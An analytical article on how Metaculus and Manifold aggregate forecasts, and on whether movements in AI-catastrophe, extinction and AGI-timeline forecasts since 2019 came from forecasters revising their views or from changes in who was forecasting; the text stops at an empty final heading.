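# Changed crowds and weak incentives in long-range AI risk forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold

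## How Metaculus and Manifold turn many forecasts into one number

Metaculus and Manifold are websites that publish running estimates of the chance of future events, including the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) kills much or all of humanity before 2100. On Metaculus, people enter probabilities and the site combines them. On Manifold, people trade shares for play money, and the share price serves as the probability. Both sites show a single number for each question, the aggregate, with a chart of its past values. When the aggregate for an AI risk question rises, readers tend to conclude that forecasters have grown more worried.

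A rise in the charted aggregate does not by itself show that forecasters changed their minds. Suppose the aggregate is a median and five people have forecast 2%, 4%, 5%, 10% and 12%, so that it stands at 5%. The median doubles to 10% if the person at 5% moves to 10%, if two new people forecast 15% and 20%, or if the people at 2% and 4% leave. The first case is updating, in which incumbents (people who have already forecast on the question) revise their numbers. The other two are composition effects, in which entrants arrive or incumbents drop out and nobody revises a forecast.

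### How Metaculus scores a forecast

Anyone can sign up and forecast on Metaculus, according to its *Less Noise, More Truth*. On a yes-or-no question, forecasters move a slider to a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%, which they can revise until the question closes. On an extinction question, someone who puts the chance at one in a million therefore has to enter at least one in a thousand.

All of Metaculus's scores build on the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of p, the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who was certain of the right outcome scores 0. Any lower probability gives a negative score, which falls without limit as p approaches zero. A confident forecaster therefore loses far more by being wrong than they gain by being right. In an example from the site's *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% on Yes gains 0.009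 if the answer is Yes and loses 2.3 if it is No.

Metaculus rescales its scores because many users found negative scores confusing. Its Baseline score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance and forecasts 80% scores +68 if it happens and −132 if it does not, for an expected score of 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or about 28. Lowering the forecast to 70% reduces the expected score to 24, and raising it to 90% reduces it to 21.

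The same holds for any belief, so the rule is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting their true probability. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports r, their expected logarithmic score is q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r). Its slope with respect to r is q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below q, zero when r equals q, and negative when r is above q.

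A scoring rule can look plausible and still reward people for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a rule awards the probability placed on the correct outcome. Someone forecasting whether a fair die will land on six would score 0.80 on average by reporting 5%, but 0.72 by reporting the honest 17%.

Probabilities on extinction questions are typically low. A forecaster who believes 5% but enters 10% scores 100 Baseline points more than they would have by entering 5% if the event happens, and about 8 points fewer if it does not. By their own estimate, the exaggeration lowers their expected score by about 2.4 points. This calculation assumes that the forecaster will be around to receive the score under either outcome, which is false for human extinction.

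Metaculus averages a forecaster's scores over the time from a question's opening to its scheduled close. Each forecast counts for as long as it stands. The time before a person's first forecast scores zero, as does any time left over when a question resolves early. Without the rule for early resolution, forecasters could score better by misstating their beliefs on any question of the form "will this happen before 2030?", which can resolve Yes at any moment but No only at the end. Their best strategy would be to forecast near 100% early on and lower it later.

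Metaculus also calculates a Peer score, which is the average difference between one forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. Peer scores on a question sum to zero, so a forecaster can gain only by being more accurate than the others. Metaculus introduced the Baseline and Peer scores in November 2023, together with medals, to replace an older points system that mixed the two kinds of comparison.

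Metaculus awards medals for accuracy, comments and question writing. In each category, the top 1% of participants win gold, the next 1% silver and the next 3% bronze. The Baseline medal is based on the sum of a forecaster's scores across questions, so it favours people who forecast a lot. The Peer medal is based on an average, adjusted so that a forecaster can't win on one lucky question.

According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, a question belongs to the shortest leaderboard period that contains both its opening and its scheduled close, and it stays there even if it closes early. A question scheduled to close in 2100 therefore adds nothing to anyone's accuracy medals this century, but its author can earn credit towards a question-writing medal in every year that it draws forecasters. Some Metaculus tournaments also pay cash, dividing a prize pool in proportion to the square of each forecaster's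 total Peer score.

### The Community Prediction and who is in it

The public aggregate on Metaculus is the Community Prediction, a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and leaves out bots by default. It numbers the forecasts from oldest (n = 1) to newest (n = N) and gives each a weight proportional to e^√n. The weighted median is the forecast at which the weights, added in order from the lowest probability to the highest, reach half the total weight.

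A median resists outliers, because an absurd forecast of 99% moves it no more than any other forecast above the middle. But the weights concentrate influence in a small group of recent forecasts. With 100 standing forecasts, the newest dozen carry about half of the total weight. With 1,800, the newest 57 or so do, about 3% of the crowd. Metaculus says it intends that, on a question with N forecasters, roughly √N of them have to enter or update a forecast to change the Community Prediction substantially. The weights depend only on the order of the forecasts, so a first-time visitor who forecast this morning counts for more than a veteran who forecast last year and still holds the same view.

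Suppose the five forecasters from the opening example entered their numbers in the order 12%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 4%. The plain and weighted medians are both 5%. If two newcomers then forecast 15% and 20%, the plain median rises to 10%, but the weighted median rises to 12% because the most recent forecasts get the most weight.

Existing forecasters who have not changed their minds can restore their weight. The button announced in Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* enters a new forecast at the old value, so it counts as recent. If enough people at one end of the range do this, the aggregate shifts even though the same people hold the same views. This shift belongs with composition effects rather than updating because it changes how much each person's opinion counts, although the membership is strictly the same.

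People can also leave. Metaculus was presenting withdrawal as a new option in early 2025. A forecaster who withdraws stops earning scores and drops out of the aggregate from that moment, while the earlier part of the chart stays as it was. Metaculus illustrates the rule with three people on a five-day question:

| Forecaster | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
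| Bailey | 60% | 60% | 60% | withdrawn | withdrawn |
| Cedar | none yet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Community Prediction | 70% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

The aggregate falls by 20 percentage points in the course of the week, and nobody revises a forecast. (The example uses plain medians, without the recency weights.)

By default, Metaculus now also withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed without the forecaster updating or reaffirming it. Forecasters get an email reminder beforehand and can change the percentage in their account settings. An untouched forecast lapses after about three days on a month-long question, but can stand for more than eight years on one that opened in 2017 and closes in 2100.

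The site's general FAQ gives no start date for automatic withdrawal and doesn't specify whether the rule applies to forecasts made before the feature existed. If it does, the earliest forecasts on the 2017 question would have begun to drop out in January 2026, and a shift in the aggregate around that time could reflect their removal. If it doesn't, forecasts from 2017 may still count in the aggregate with very little weight.

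For years Metaculus also computed a skill-weighted aggregate called the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with better records on resolved questions. According to Metaculus, the model then extremised the result, or pushed the combined probability away from 50%, to correct for systematic human biases.

An influx of people without a track record should move the Metaculus Prediction less than it moves the Community Prediction, so comparing the two could help detect a composition effect. But Metaculus hid the Metaculus Prediction until a question closed, which for a question about 2100 meant indefinitely. It deprecated the measure in November 2024, and only a record remains, in a tool called the Aggregation Explorer.

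On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction was only slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes as 1 and No as 0, so lower is better.) It is much harder to know whether skill on these resolved questions carries over to forecasts about the end of the century.

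### How a Manifold price forms

Metaculus forecasters cannot show how much they would stake on a number. A critic quoted in *Metaculus and medians* objected that this gives someone bluffing on a topic as much weight as an expert. Someone replied in the same discussion that giving each user one vote and taking the median shuts out most of the cranks. Manifold, by contrast, lets people bet more when they are more confident, or when they have more to bet.

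Manifold's currency is mana, a play money written Ṁ. In a yes-or-no market, a YES share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens, and a NO share pays Ṁ1 if it does not. One share of each together always pays Ṁ1, so the site can exchange Ṁ1 for a pair or a pair for Ṁ1. If a YES share costs Ṁ0.05, a trader who thinks the event is more than 5% likely expects to profit by buying it, which is why the price can be read as a probability.

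Traders need no human counterparty. An automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of both kinds of share, quotes a price for every trade. In the simplest design the program keeps the product of the two holdings constant, and the price of YES equals the NO shares in the pool divided by all the shares in it. (Manifold's version adds an exponent to the formula so that a market can open at any probability with equal holdings on both sides.)

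Suppose the pool holds 1,900 YES and 100 NO shares, so the price is 100/2,000, or 5%. A trader who thinks the probability is 10% spends Ṁ45. The program turns the money into 45 YES and 45 NO shares, adds them to the pool, and then gives the trader YES shares until the number of YES shares in the pool times the number of NO shares is back to 190,000. The trader gets about 635 YES shares at an average cost of Ṁ0.07 each, and the price rises to about 10%.

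A trader's balance limits how far they can move the price. In the same pool, someone with only Ṁ10 to spend lifts the price from 5% to 6%, however strong their evidence, while someone who spends Ṁ200 lifts it to 32%. In a larger pool, each trade moves the price less. Wealth on Manifold partly reflects past success, so traders with better records tend to have more influence on the price. But people can also get mana through bonuses and purchases, and a careless trader with a large balance can move the price in a small pool as easily as a careful one.

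A sceptic who still thinks the probability is 5% can buy NO shares to bring the new price back down. An existing forecaster on Metaculus couldn't do this, because each has only one forecast to give. But correcting a Manifold price is expensive when probabilities are low. NO shares cost over Ṁ0.90 each in this range, so the sceptic has to put up about Ṁ592 to undo a purchase that cost Ṁ45. In a market that runs to 2100, that stake could be tied up for decades, though Manifold has tried to ease this with loans.

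Unlike the Metaculus aggregate, a Manifold price isn't calculated from a list of forecasters. It stays where the last trade left it, and a trader's past trades don't expire or lose weight when they stop visiting the site. One new trader with a large balance can change the price even if several hundred existing traders do nothing.

On Manifold, the person who creates a market normally also resolves it, though moderators can step in. Creators have wide discretion in writing the terms. The creator of *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* promised not to trade in it, but said that if there was no clear result, the market would resolve to the creator's own probability estimate. If a market can't be answered, its creator can resolve it N/A, which cancels it and returns traders' stakes. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators resolve questions, and they annul those with defective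 terms.

### What the main questions ask

The broadest question is *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, by the Metaculus user jzima. It opened on 12 November 2017, closes on 2 January 2100 and has drawn about 1,800 forecasters. It covers every cause of extinction, so its forecast can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

Two further questions belong to Metaculus' Ragnarök series, which defines a global catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) asks whether such a catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a failure of artificial intelligence. The question opened on 13 October 2018 and closes on 1 January 2100. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more. It opened on 13 January 2019 and closes on 31 December 2099, with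 resolution scheduled for June 2101.

Both Ragnarök questions are conditional, so neither gives the chance of an AI disaster by itself. Finding the probability of near extinction through AI requires multiplying three aggregates: the chance of any global catastrophe, the chance that AI is the cause given a catastrophe, and the chance that the death toll reaches 95% given an AI catastrophe. Each aggregate comes from a different group of forecasters. The 2018 question has had 410 and the 2019 question 309, so the product can change when the crowd changes on any of the three pages.

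Manifold's market covers the risk in a single question, whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100. Its threshold is far higher than that of Metaculus's 2018 Ragnarök question. An AI disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would count as a catastrophe on Metaculus but would not be enough to resolve the Manifold market to YES.

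## How the risk forecasts moved, and the case that forecasters changed their minds

Between the autumn of 2024 and the summer of 2026, the aggregate Metaculus forecast that AI would be the cause of any global catastrophe fell from over a third to a quarter. The forecast for near extinction if an AI catastrophe occurs fell further, from 68% to 30% in about a year. The forecast for human extinction from any cause stayed near 1%.

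The table shows forecasts from saved copies of the question pages. It includes the chance of any global catastrophe, which forecasters estimate in Tamay Besiroglu's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), part of the Ragnarök series that Besiroglu started.

| Question | Date | Aggregate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of any catastrophe | September 2024 | 35% | 368 |
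| AI share of any catastrophe | October 2024 | 37% | not shown |
| AI share of any catastrophe | early 2025 | about 40% | not shown |
| AI share of any catastrophe | probably March 2025 | 30% | 384 |
| AI share of any catastrophe | August 2025 | 28% | 410 |
| AI share of any catastrophe | June 2026 | 25% | 468 |
| Near extinction given an AI catastrophe | October 2024 | 68% | 226 |
| Near extinction given an AI catastrophe | December 2024 | 57% | 230 |
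| Near extinction given an AI catastrophe | early 2025 | 50% | not shown |
| Near extinction given an AI catastrophe | mid-2025 | 25% | not shown |
| Near extinction given an AI catastrophe | September 2025 | 30% | 309 |
| Any global catastrophe | October 2024 | 30% | 347 |
| Any global catastrophe | early 2025 | 33% | not shown |
| Any global catastrophe | August 2025 | 35% | 398 |
| Any global catastrophe | late October 2025 | 35% | 413 |
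| Human extinction, any cause | July 2019 | 1% | not shown |
| Human extinction, any cause | March 2024 | 2% | not shown |
| Human extinction, any cause | January 2025 | 1% | 1,285 |
| Human extinction, any cause | October 2025 | 1% | about 1,800 |

Some dates are approximate. The copy with 384 forecasters dates from either October 2024 or March 2025. March fits better, because the same question had only 368 forecasters on Metaculus in September 2024. The near-extinction reading with 309 forecasters could be as late as November 2025.

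The forecasters behind these medians disagreed widely. When the AI share was 30%, the middle half of the forecasts on Metaculus ran from 10% to 66.6%. By August 2025 that range was 13% to 54%. The top of the range had fallen by almost 13 percentage points while the median had fallen by only two, so either people with high forecasts had lowered them or their forecasts now counted for less.

Forecasters on the near-extinction question were even more divided. In early 2025 the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 15% to 87.5%. When forecasts are this spread out, few can be close to the median, and a small change in the balance between low and high forecasters can move it a long way.

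The extinction question has the longest record and has moved the least. In a database of existential risk estimates, Michael Aird (2020) recorded a median of 1% and a mean of 8% for July 2019. In January 2025 the median on jzima's question was again 1%, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.1% to 8%. The site accepts no forecast below 0.1%, so about a quarter of the weight was at the minimum, and those forecasters could not go lower if they became more optimistic.

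### Besiroglu's skill-weighted estimates

The best evidence that experienced forecasters changed their minds comes from the Metaculus Prediction, the site's skill-weighted aggregate, in which newcomers had little influence. In *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, Besiroglu (2021) used it to estimate the chance of each kind of catastrophe by 2100. He updated the numbers in June 2022 and September 2023.

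| Estimate for 2100 | February 2021 | June 2022 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 3.99% | 3.06% | 6.16% |
| AI near extinction | 1.88% | 1.56% | 3.39% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4.18% | 1.87% | 2.86% |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 4.18% | 2.21% | 1.52% |

In the fifteen months from June 2022, the estimate for an AI catastrophe doubled, and the estimate for near extinction caused by AI slightly more than doubled. Near extinction here means that the population falls by at least 95% within 25 years.

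Besiroglu's post is easy to misread because it has gone through several versions. He labelled the June 2022 numbers as the ones he first posted, but his first version had appeared sixteen months earlier with a different table. The nuclear figure was 4.18% in the first version and 1.87% in June 2022. The post also keeps old summed totals above the newer table, so its total for near extinction from all causes is lower than the 2023 figure for AI alone.

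The 2021 numbers also remained in use. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk from June to October 2022 and presented its results alongside a Metaculus figure of 3.99% for an AI catastrophe. But Besiroglu's estimate had fallen to 3.06% by the time the tournament began.

The size of the increase depends on the starting point. From February 2021 to September 2023, the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose by about half and the one for near extinction by 80%, which are large increases but less than a doubling.

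Besiroglu's undated essay *A Global Catastrophe This Century* put the chance of near extinction through AI at 2.6%, also from the skill-weighted predictions. The essay probably dates from the first half of 2022. It uses forecasts for "other risks", and Metaculus opened a question on such risks on 29 December 2021. Its total of about 2,700 predictions also falls between the nearly 2,000 of February 2021 and the 3,000 or more that Besiroglu reported later.

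If so, the estimate went from 1.88% to 2.6%, fell to 1.56% within six months, and then more than doubled. Experienced forecasters may have changed their minds twice, but an aggregate that can fall by two fifths so quickly is also quite noisy. Some of the later rise may have been a recovery from an unusually low reading.

The other rows of the table provide a better argument that forecasters changed their minds. Every row includes the chance of any global catastrophe as a factor, so if forecasters had only become gloomier about catastrophes in general, all the rows would have risen in the same proportion. Instead, the AI estimate doubled, the nuclear estimate rose by half, and the estimate for engineered pathogens fell by nearly a third. The total for causes other than AI was 6.6% in June 2022 and 6.5% in September 2023, so the shift over those fifteen months was specific to AI.

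Nearly all of the increase in the AI near-extinction forecast came from a higher chance of an AI catastrophe, while forecasters' estimate of how deadly one would be changed little. Dividing the near-extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast gives the implied chance that an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, which was 51% in June 2022 and 55% in September 2023.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two updates. This gave forecasters an obvious reason to revise, since a capable chatbot should affect a forecast about AI. But it also gave people who had never thought about these questions a reason to visit Metaculus, so the timing alone can't show how much of the movement came from forecasters changing their minds and how much from a change in who was forecasting.

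### How much a newcomer counts

According to Besiroglu, the skill weights were typically based on many hundreds of resolved forecasts. Someone who signed up in early 2023 because of ChatGPT had none, so the model had no data to justify giving them much weight.

A made-up example shows how much protection this offers. Suppose ten veterans forecast 3% and ten newcomers forecast 10%. With equal weights the average is 6.5%, so the newcomers have more than doubled it. If each newcomer has a tenth of a veteran's weight, the average is only 3.6%. It would take 75 newcomers at 10% to raise it to 6%. (The actual model was more complicated than a weighted average, and these weights are purely illustrative.)

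An influx that large is hard to reconcile with the Metaculus record. The AI-share question had only 368 forecasters in September 2024, six years after it opened. Newcomers could have outnumbered veterans by 7.5 to one only if the question had at most about 43 forecasters in June 2022. Besiroglu's essay, probably from earlier in 2022, mentions hundreds of forecasters across the series. So if the model gave inexperienced forecasters about a tenth of a veteran's weight, they probably didn't cause the doubling alone.

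This is strong evidence against one version of the composition effect, but skill weighting doesn't stop experienced newcomers from moving the average. A forecaster with hundreds of resolved predictions on elections and economics could have first answered the AI questions in 2023 and had full weight from the first day. In the example, adding eight such people at 10% would raise the average from 3% to 6.1%, even if none of the original ten changed their forecasts.

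Besiroglu warned that the people most worried about global catastrophes may also be the most likely to enter and update forecasts about them. If this was true of Metaculus veterans in 2023, those who joined the AI questions would have been more worried than those who stayed away, and the skill-weighted aggregate would have risen even if veterans as a whole had not changed their minds.

Besiroglu counted nearly 2,000 predictions across the series in February 2021 and around 5,000 in September 2023. The increase could come from new forecasters joining or from existing ones changing their minds, because the count includes both first forecasts and revisions.

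The weights given to forecasters could also change. Questions on other subjects kept resolving between June 2022 and September 2023, and each result changed the track records of the people who had forecast on it. If forecasters who were worried about AI did well on those questions, their AI forecasts would have gained weight without being revised, which would also be a composition effect.

Extremising could also have moved the aggregate. According to Besiroglu, the model pushed low probabilities even lower when many forecasters with strong records agreed. If they agreed less, the model would push less and the aggregate would rise, even if their average opinion stayed the same.

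None of these possibilities is known to have occurred, but Besiroglu published aggregates rather than the histories of individual forecasters, and ruling them out would take something like a panel that follows the same people. The simplest explanation for a large part of the rise still looks to be that existing forecasters changed their minds. This requires only that people with good records noticed a conspicuous change in AI, whereas the alternatives require that experienced newcomers leaned toward higher forecasts or that the weights shifted toward people who gave them.

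It is unclear whether those forecasters were right to revise, because they earned their weights on questions that resolved within months or a few years. Besiroglu judged that the system performed well on such questions but found little evidence that the skill carried over to forecasts decades ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute also notes limited evidence that the accuracy of superforecasters, who have outstanding records on mostly short-range questions, extends to long-range forecasts or to technical subjects such as AI.

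There is little direct testimony that forecasters changed their minds. Michael Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, quotes a forum user called Linch, who thought that one of their comments had "arguably" changed the community's estimates by about 10%. Readers may have revised their forecasts because of the comment's argument. But the effect is Linch's guess, and the comment could also have moved the estimates by bringing in people who had not forecast before.

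### The fall after 2024

Besiroglu's last table dates from September 2023, and Metaculus retired the skill-weighted aggregate the following year. The later readings are all Community Predictions, which tended to be much higher on these questions. Dickens, for example, gives a 12.16% chance of a population fall of more than 95% according to the Community Prediction and 3.66% according to the Metaculus Prediction. (The smaller number equals the sum of the near-extinction rows in Besiroglu's September 2023 table, so it was probably almost two years old when Dickens used it.)

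In October 2024 the Community Predictions on Metaculus were 30% for any catastrophe, 37% for AI as the cause if one occurs, and 68% for near extinction given an AI catastrophe. Their product is 7.5%, more than twice Besiroglu's 3.39% from a year earlier. Much or all of this difference could come from the switch between aggregates, so a chart combining the two series could show a jump that never happened.

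A like-for-like comparison, however, shows almost no change in the community's implied estimate between 2019 and 2024. Besiroglu (2019) published an early summary of the results in *Ragnarök series* that October. The community forecasts of 2019 put near extinction through AI at 7.3%, practically the same as the product for October 2024. The estimate may have moved a good deal during those five years, which included the arrival of ChatGPT.

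The product then fell by more than half, to 2.9% (35% × 28% × 30%) with the readings from August and September 2025. The AI share had fallen further, to 25%, on Metaculus by 21 June 2026. These declines after early 2025, along with the dip in Besiroglu's series before June 2022, mean that the forecasts don't show steadily rising alarm.

The forecasts could have fallen because forecasters became less worried, and the readings allow a fairly coherent account of what they might have concluded. Multiplying only the first two factors gives the chance of an AI catastrophe of any size, which fell from 11.1% in October 2024 to 9.8% in August 2025. The chance that an AI catastrophe would stop short of near extinction rose from 3.6% to 6.9%. On this account, forecasters thought an AI catastrophe was nearly as likely as before, but much more likely to leave large numbers of survivors.

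This would be the reverse of what happened between 2022 and 2023, when the chance of an AI catastrophe doubled and its expected severity hardly changed. In 2025, forecasters could have learned something new about severity. But this account relies on multiplying medians from three separate crowds, and the factor that accounts for most of the change came from the smallest crowd.

Part of the fall happened when there were hardly any new forecasters. Between October and December 2024, the near-extinction aggregate dropped from 68% to 57%, while the number of forecasters on Metaculus rose from 226 to 230. Some of the original 226 probably lowered their forecasts.

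The small number of new forecasters does not prove that existing forecasters changed their minds, because the median gives recent forecasts more weight. If all 230 forecasts still stood, the newest four carried about 13% of the total weight. If those four came from newcomers with low forecasts, they would have pulled the weighted median down to roughly the 42nd percentile of the older forecasts. If forecasts were spread evenly over the range seen in early 2025, that shift would account for the whole drop of about 11 percentage points. Revisions by existing forecasters are still the more likely cause, because all four newcomers would have had to forecast below the new median.

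The chance of any catastrophe is a smaller example. In mid-October 2025, a list on jzima's page showed it at 33% with 413 forecasters. By the end of the month, Besiroglu's own page showed it at 35%, still with 413. If both counts were current, first-time forecasters didn't cause the two-point rise, though a few people withdrawing or reaffirming their forecasts could have.

Two different crowds also seem to have lowered their forecasts at about the same time. The near-extinction aggregate on Metaculus was down to 25% around the middle of 2025 and had recovered to 30% by September. In a July post, Dickens gave the chance of human extinction as 0.3%, and a commenter put it at 0.5%. That forecast was back at 1% by October. A shift in opinion would explain this well, because a forecaster who decides that AI disasters are survivable should lower both numbers. But a group of sceptical visitors who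 forecast on both pages would have the same effect.

Dickens thought that the levels of these two forecasts contradicted each other, but the commenter disagreed. The commenter calculated a 3.5% chance that the population falls to a twentieth of its present size or less, compared with the 0.5% chance of extinction. Both can be right if about one in seven such collapses leads to extinction. Forecasters can therefore substantially revise their views of near extinction while the extinction forecast stays near 1%, provided that they also revise their estimate of the chance that the survivors die out.

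Metaculus's figures show that the crowd changed. From December 2024 to September 2025, the number of forecasters on the near-extinction question grew by about a third, from 230 to 309, while the aggregate forecast fell from 57% to 30%. Attributing that fall entirely to changed minds assumes that the 79 additional forecasters didn't shift the balance of opinion.

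## The case that the crowd changed

In early April 2022, Metaculus's forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from about 2042 to 2036. AGI loosely means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person, but the question used a weaker definition. It required a single system that could pass four tests, including the mathematics section of a college entrance exam and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

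*6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the change a massive update and attributed it to recent research papers. Commenters pointed instead to the number of forecasters. About 60 people had joined the question within a few days, and over the month the count had risen from 284 to 354. One commenter suspected that excitement about the papers and panic on the forum LessWrong had brought many new visitors to the page. The objection raised in the discussion was that the chart looked the same whether previous forecasters had moved to earlier dates or new forecasters who already held earlier dates had joined.

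In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), the writer Scott Alexander was also puzzled that the forecast had gone from about 20 years away to about 10, since he could think of four or five equally exciting results from the previous decade. He wondered whether the mood on LessWrong had contributed. Many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read the site, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had just announced there that he had become extremely pessimistic. Pessimism could have shortened the forecast by spreading among existing forecasters, without any change in the crowd, or by bringing pessimistic readers to Metaculus for the first time.

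In another forum discussion, *What are the numbers in mind for the super short AGI*, a commenter warned readers to factor in the "inflow of additional forecasters". Nobody in either discussion could say how large the correction should be.

The date had also swung widely before. According to one commenter, it was 2032 in August 2020 and had moved to 2047 by October 2021. Much of the April 2022 shift therefore returned the forecast to where it had been less than two years earlier.

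### Forecaster counts before and after ChatGPT

The obvious time to look for newcomers who may have moved the AI forecasts is after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The table gives the counts for two AGI questions. The spring 2022 discussion was about Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). The other, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), has harder tests, including being interrogated by a human judge for two hours and assembling a car.

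| Question | Date | Aggregate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | early 2020 | 2050 | about 20 |
| Weakly general AI | March 2022 | about 2042 | 284 |
| Weakly general AI | April 2022 | 2036 | 354 |
| Weakly general AI | around spring 2023 | January 2026 | 747 |
| Weakly general AI | December 2024 | December 2026 | 1,554 |
| Weakly general AI | July 2025 | May 2027 | 1,663 |
| General AI | February 2025 | April 2030 | 1,499 |
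| General AI | August 2025 | July 2032 | 1,741 |

The count of 747 comes from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, an undated article written after GPT-4's release. The crowd had more than doubled since April 2022, so most of the people behind the new forecast had not been part of the old one. The article, however, gives advances in language models as the probable reason for the earlier date.

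Metaculus's public pages don't show how many of those 393 extra forecasters came because of ChatGPT. No count is available between April 2022 and the spring of 2023. For the risk questions, the earliest available counts are from September 2024 for the AI share of catastrophes, October 2024 for near extinction and January 2025 for human extinction. Gaia Dempsey, then the chief executive, reviewed the year ChatGPT appeared in a letter, *Metaculus Year in Review 2022*. She reported that the site had passed a million predictions but gave no number of new forecasters.

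Even complete counts would not show all turnover, because people leave as well as join. One copy of jzima's extinction question from around October 2025 shows 1,800 forecasters and 371 comments, while another from around the same time shows 1,700 forecasters and 374 comments. Comments normally accumulate, so the second copy is probably later, and the displayed number of forecasters seems to have fallen. If so, a rise of 79 forecasters could mean that 79 people joined, or that 120 joined and 41 dropped out.

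A large influx of forecasters need not move the forecast far. Between April 2022 and the spring of 2023, the crowd on the weaker question doubled and the forecast date moved ten years earlier. By December 2024 the crowd on Metaculus had doubled again, but the date was only eleven months later than in the spring of 2023.

The timing also counts against visitors drawn by ChatGPT as the cause of the main change. The blog post *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) logs the weaker question's forecast date, which was November 2032 on 19 April 2022, January 2029 on 19 June and March 2029 on 3 July. On 9 December, nine days after the release of ChatGPT, it was 30 October 2027. The blogger concluded that if ChatGPT had moved the forecast, it was "not by much".

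The Metaculus forecast from just before the release supports the blogger. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that on 31 October 2022 the forecast date was 2028. The forecast can't have moved by more than about 14 months between then and 9 December, but it had moved by about 13 years during the spring.

Forecasters with good records were also giving early dates by the summer of 2022. In July 2020, Metaculus asked what arrival date for AGI top forecasters would give on 1 July 2022. Their answer was June 2030, almost certainly for the weaker AGI question, because the harder one didn't open until August 2020. This was only about 15 months later than the general crowd's date, which was March 2029 two days after the resolution date. The 81 people who predicted the top forecasters' answer had expected May 2035. Unless the top forecasters had held unusually early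 dates all along, many of them must have changed their minds.

Some readers of the charts place the turning point even earlier. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a 2023 LessWrong post, plots the predicted date for the harder question over time. One commenter saw the date drift later through 2021 and then move earlier from about December. The commenter couldn't find a cause, because the impressive models that might have explained the reversal came out from February 2022 onwards.

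A reversal in December 2021 would predate both ChatGPT and the crowd that arrived in April, but the evidence for that month is weak. One commenter pointed out that some forecasts made in early 2022 predicted later dates than those made in late 2021. Another thought the plot could equally show one steep change in early 2022 with little movement afterwards. The fitted trend also depends on which forecasts are included. The predicted date moved 5.5 years earlier per calendar year over the whole history, but 16 years earlier per year when only forecasts from 2022 on were used. The steeper trend would have put the arrival of AGI at October 31, 2023.

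So ChatGPT's newcomers probably didn't start the trend, although they may have extended it. The argument that the crowd changed still applies to the spring of 2022, when the crowd grew by a quarter in a month. It is harder to apply to forecasts of risk. In June 2022, after the forecast AGI date had moved much closer, the skill-weighted estimates of AI catastrophe were lower than in early 2021, so the forecasters with the most weight had not yet become more worried about disaster.

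### How far newcomers can move a mean

For an ordinary average, it is easy to separate the two explanations. If nobody leaves, the change in the mean is the sum of two parts:

- the incumbents' share of the new crowd × the change in the incumbents' own mean
- the entrants' share of the new crowd × the distance between the entrants' mean and the old mean

Suppose 200 incumbents raise their average forecast from 5% to 6%, while 50 entrants arrive with an average of 15%. The mean rises from 5% to 7.8%, or 2.8 percentage points. The incumbents contribute 0.8 points (0.8 × 1) and the entrants contribute 2 (0.2 × 10), so a fifth of the crowd accounts for over 70% of the rise. A reader who attributed the whole rise to changed minds would think the incumbents had revised their forecasts by almost three times as much as they did.

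The same formula limits how far a small group can move the aggregate. In the spring of 2022, the 70 newcomers made up about 20% of the 354 forecasters. If the aggregate had been a mean and no existing forecaster had revised, the newcomers would have needed an average AGI arrival date of 2012, 30 years earlier than the old average, to move it six years earlier.

The formula can be applied more seriously to the near-extinction question because the histograms on Metaculus showed a mean as well as a median. The mean was 60.0% in October 2024, with 226 forecasters, and 55.5% in December, with 230. If all four newcomers had forecast 0%, they would have lowered an unweighted mean only to 59.0%. The other 3.5 points would have had to come from existing forecasters lowering or withdrawing their forecasts.

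This would be good evidence of updating if the displayed mean counts everyone equally. If it uses the same recency weights as the median, which gave the four newest forecasts about 13% of the total weight, four newcomers whose forecasts averaged about 26% could have caused the whole fall. Forecasts around 26% would have been ordinary on this question, where a quarter of the crowd was at or below 15%.

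### How far newcomers can move a median

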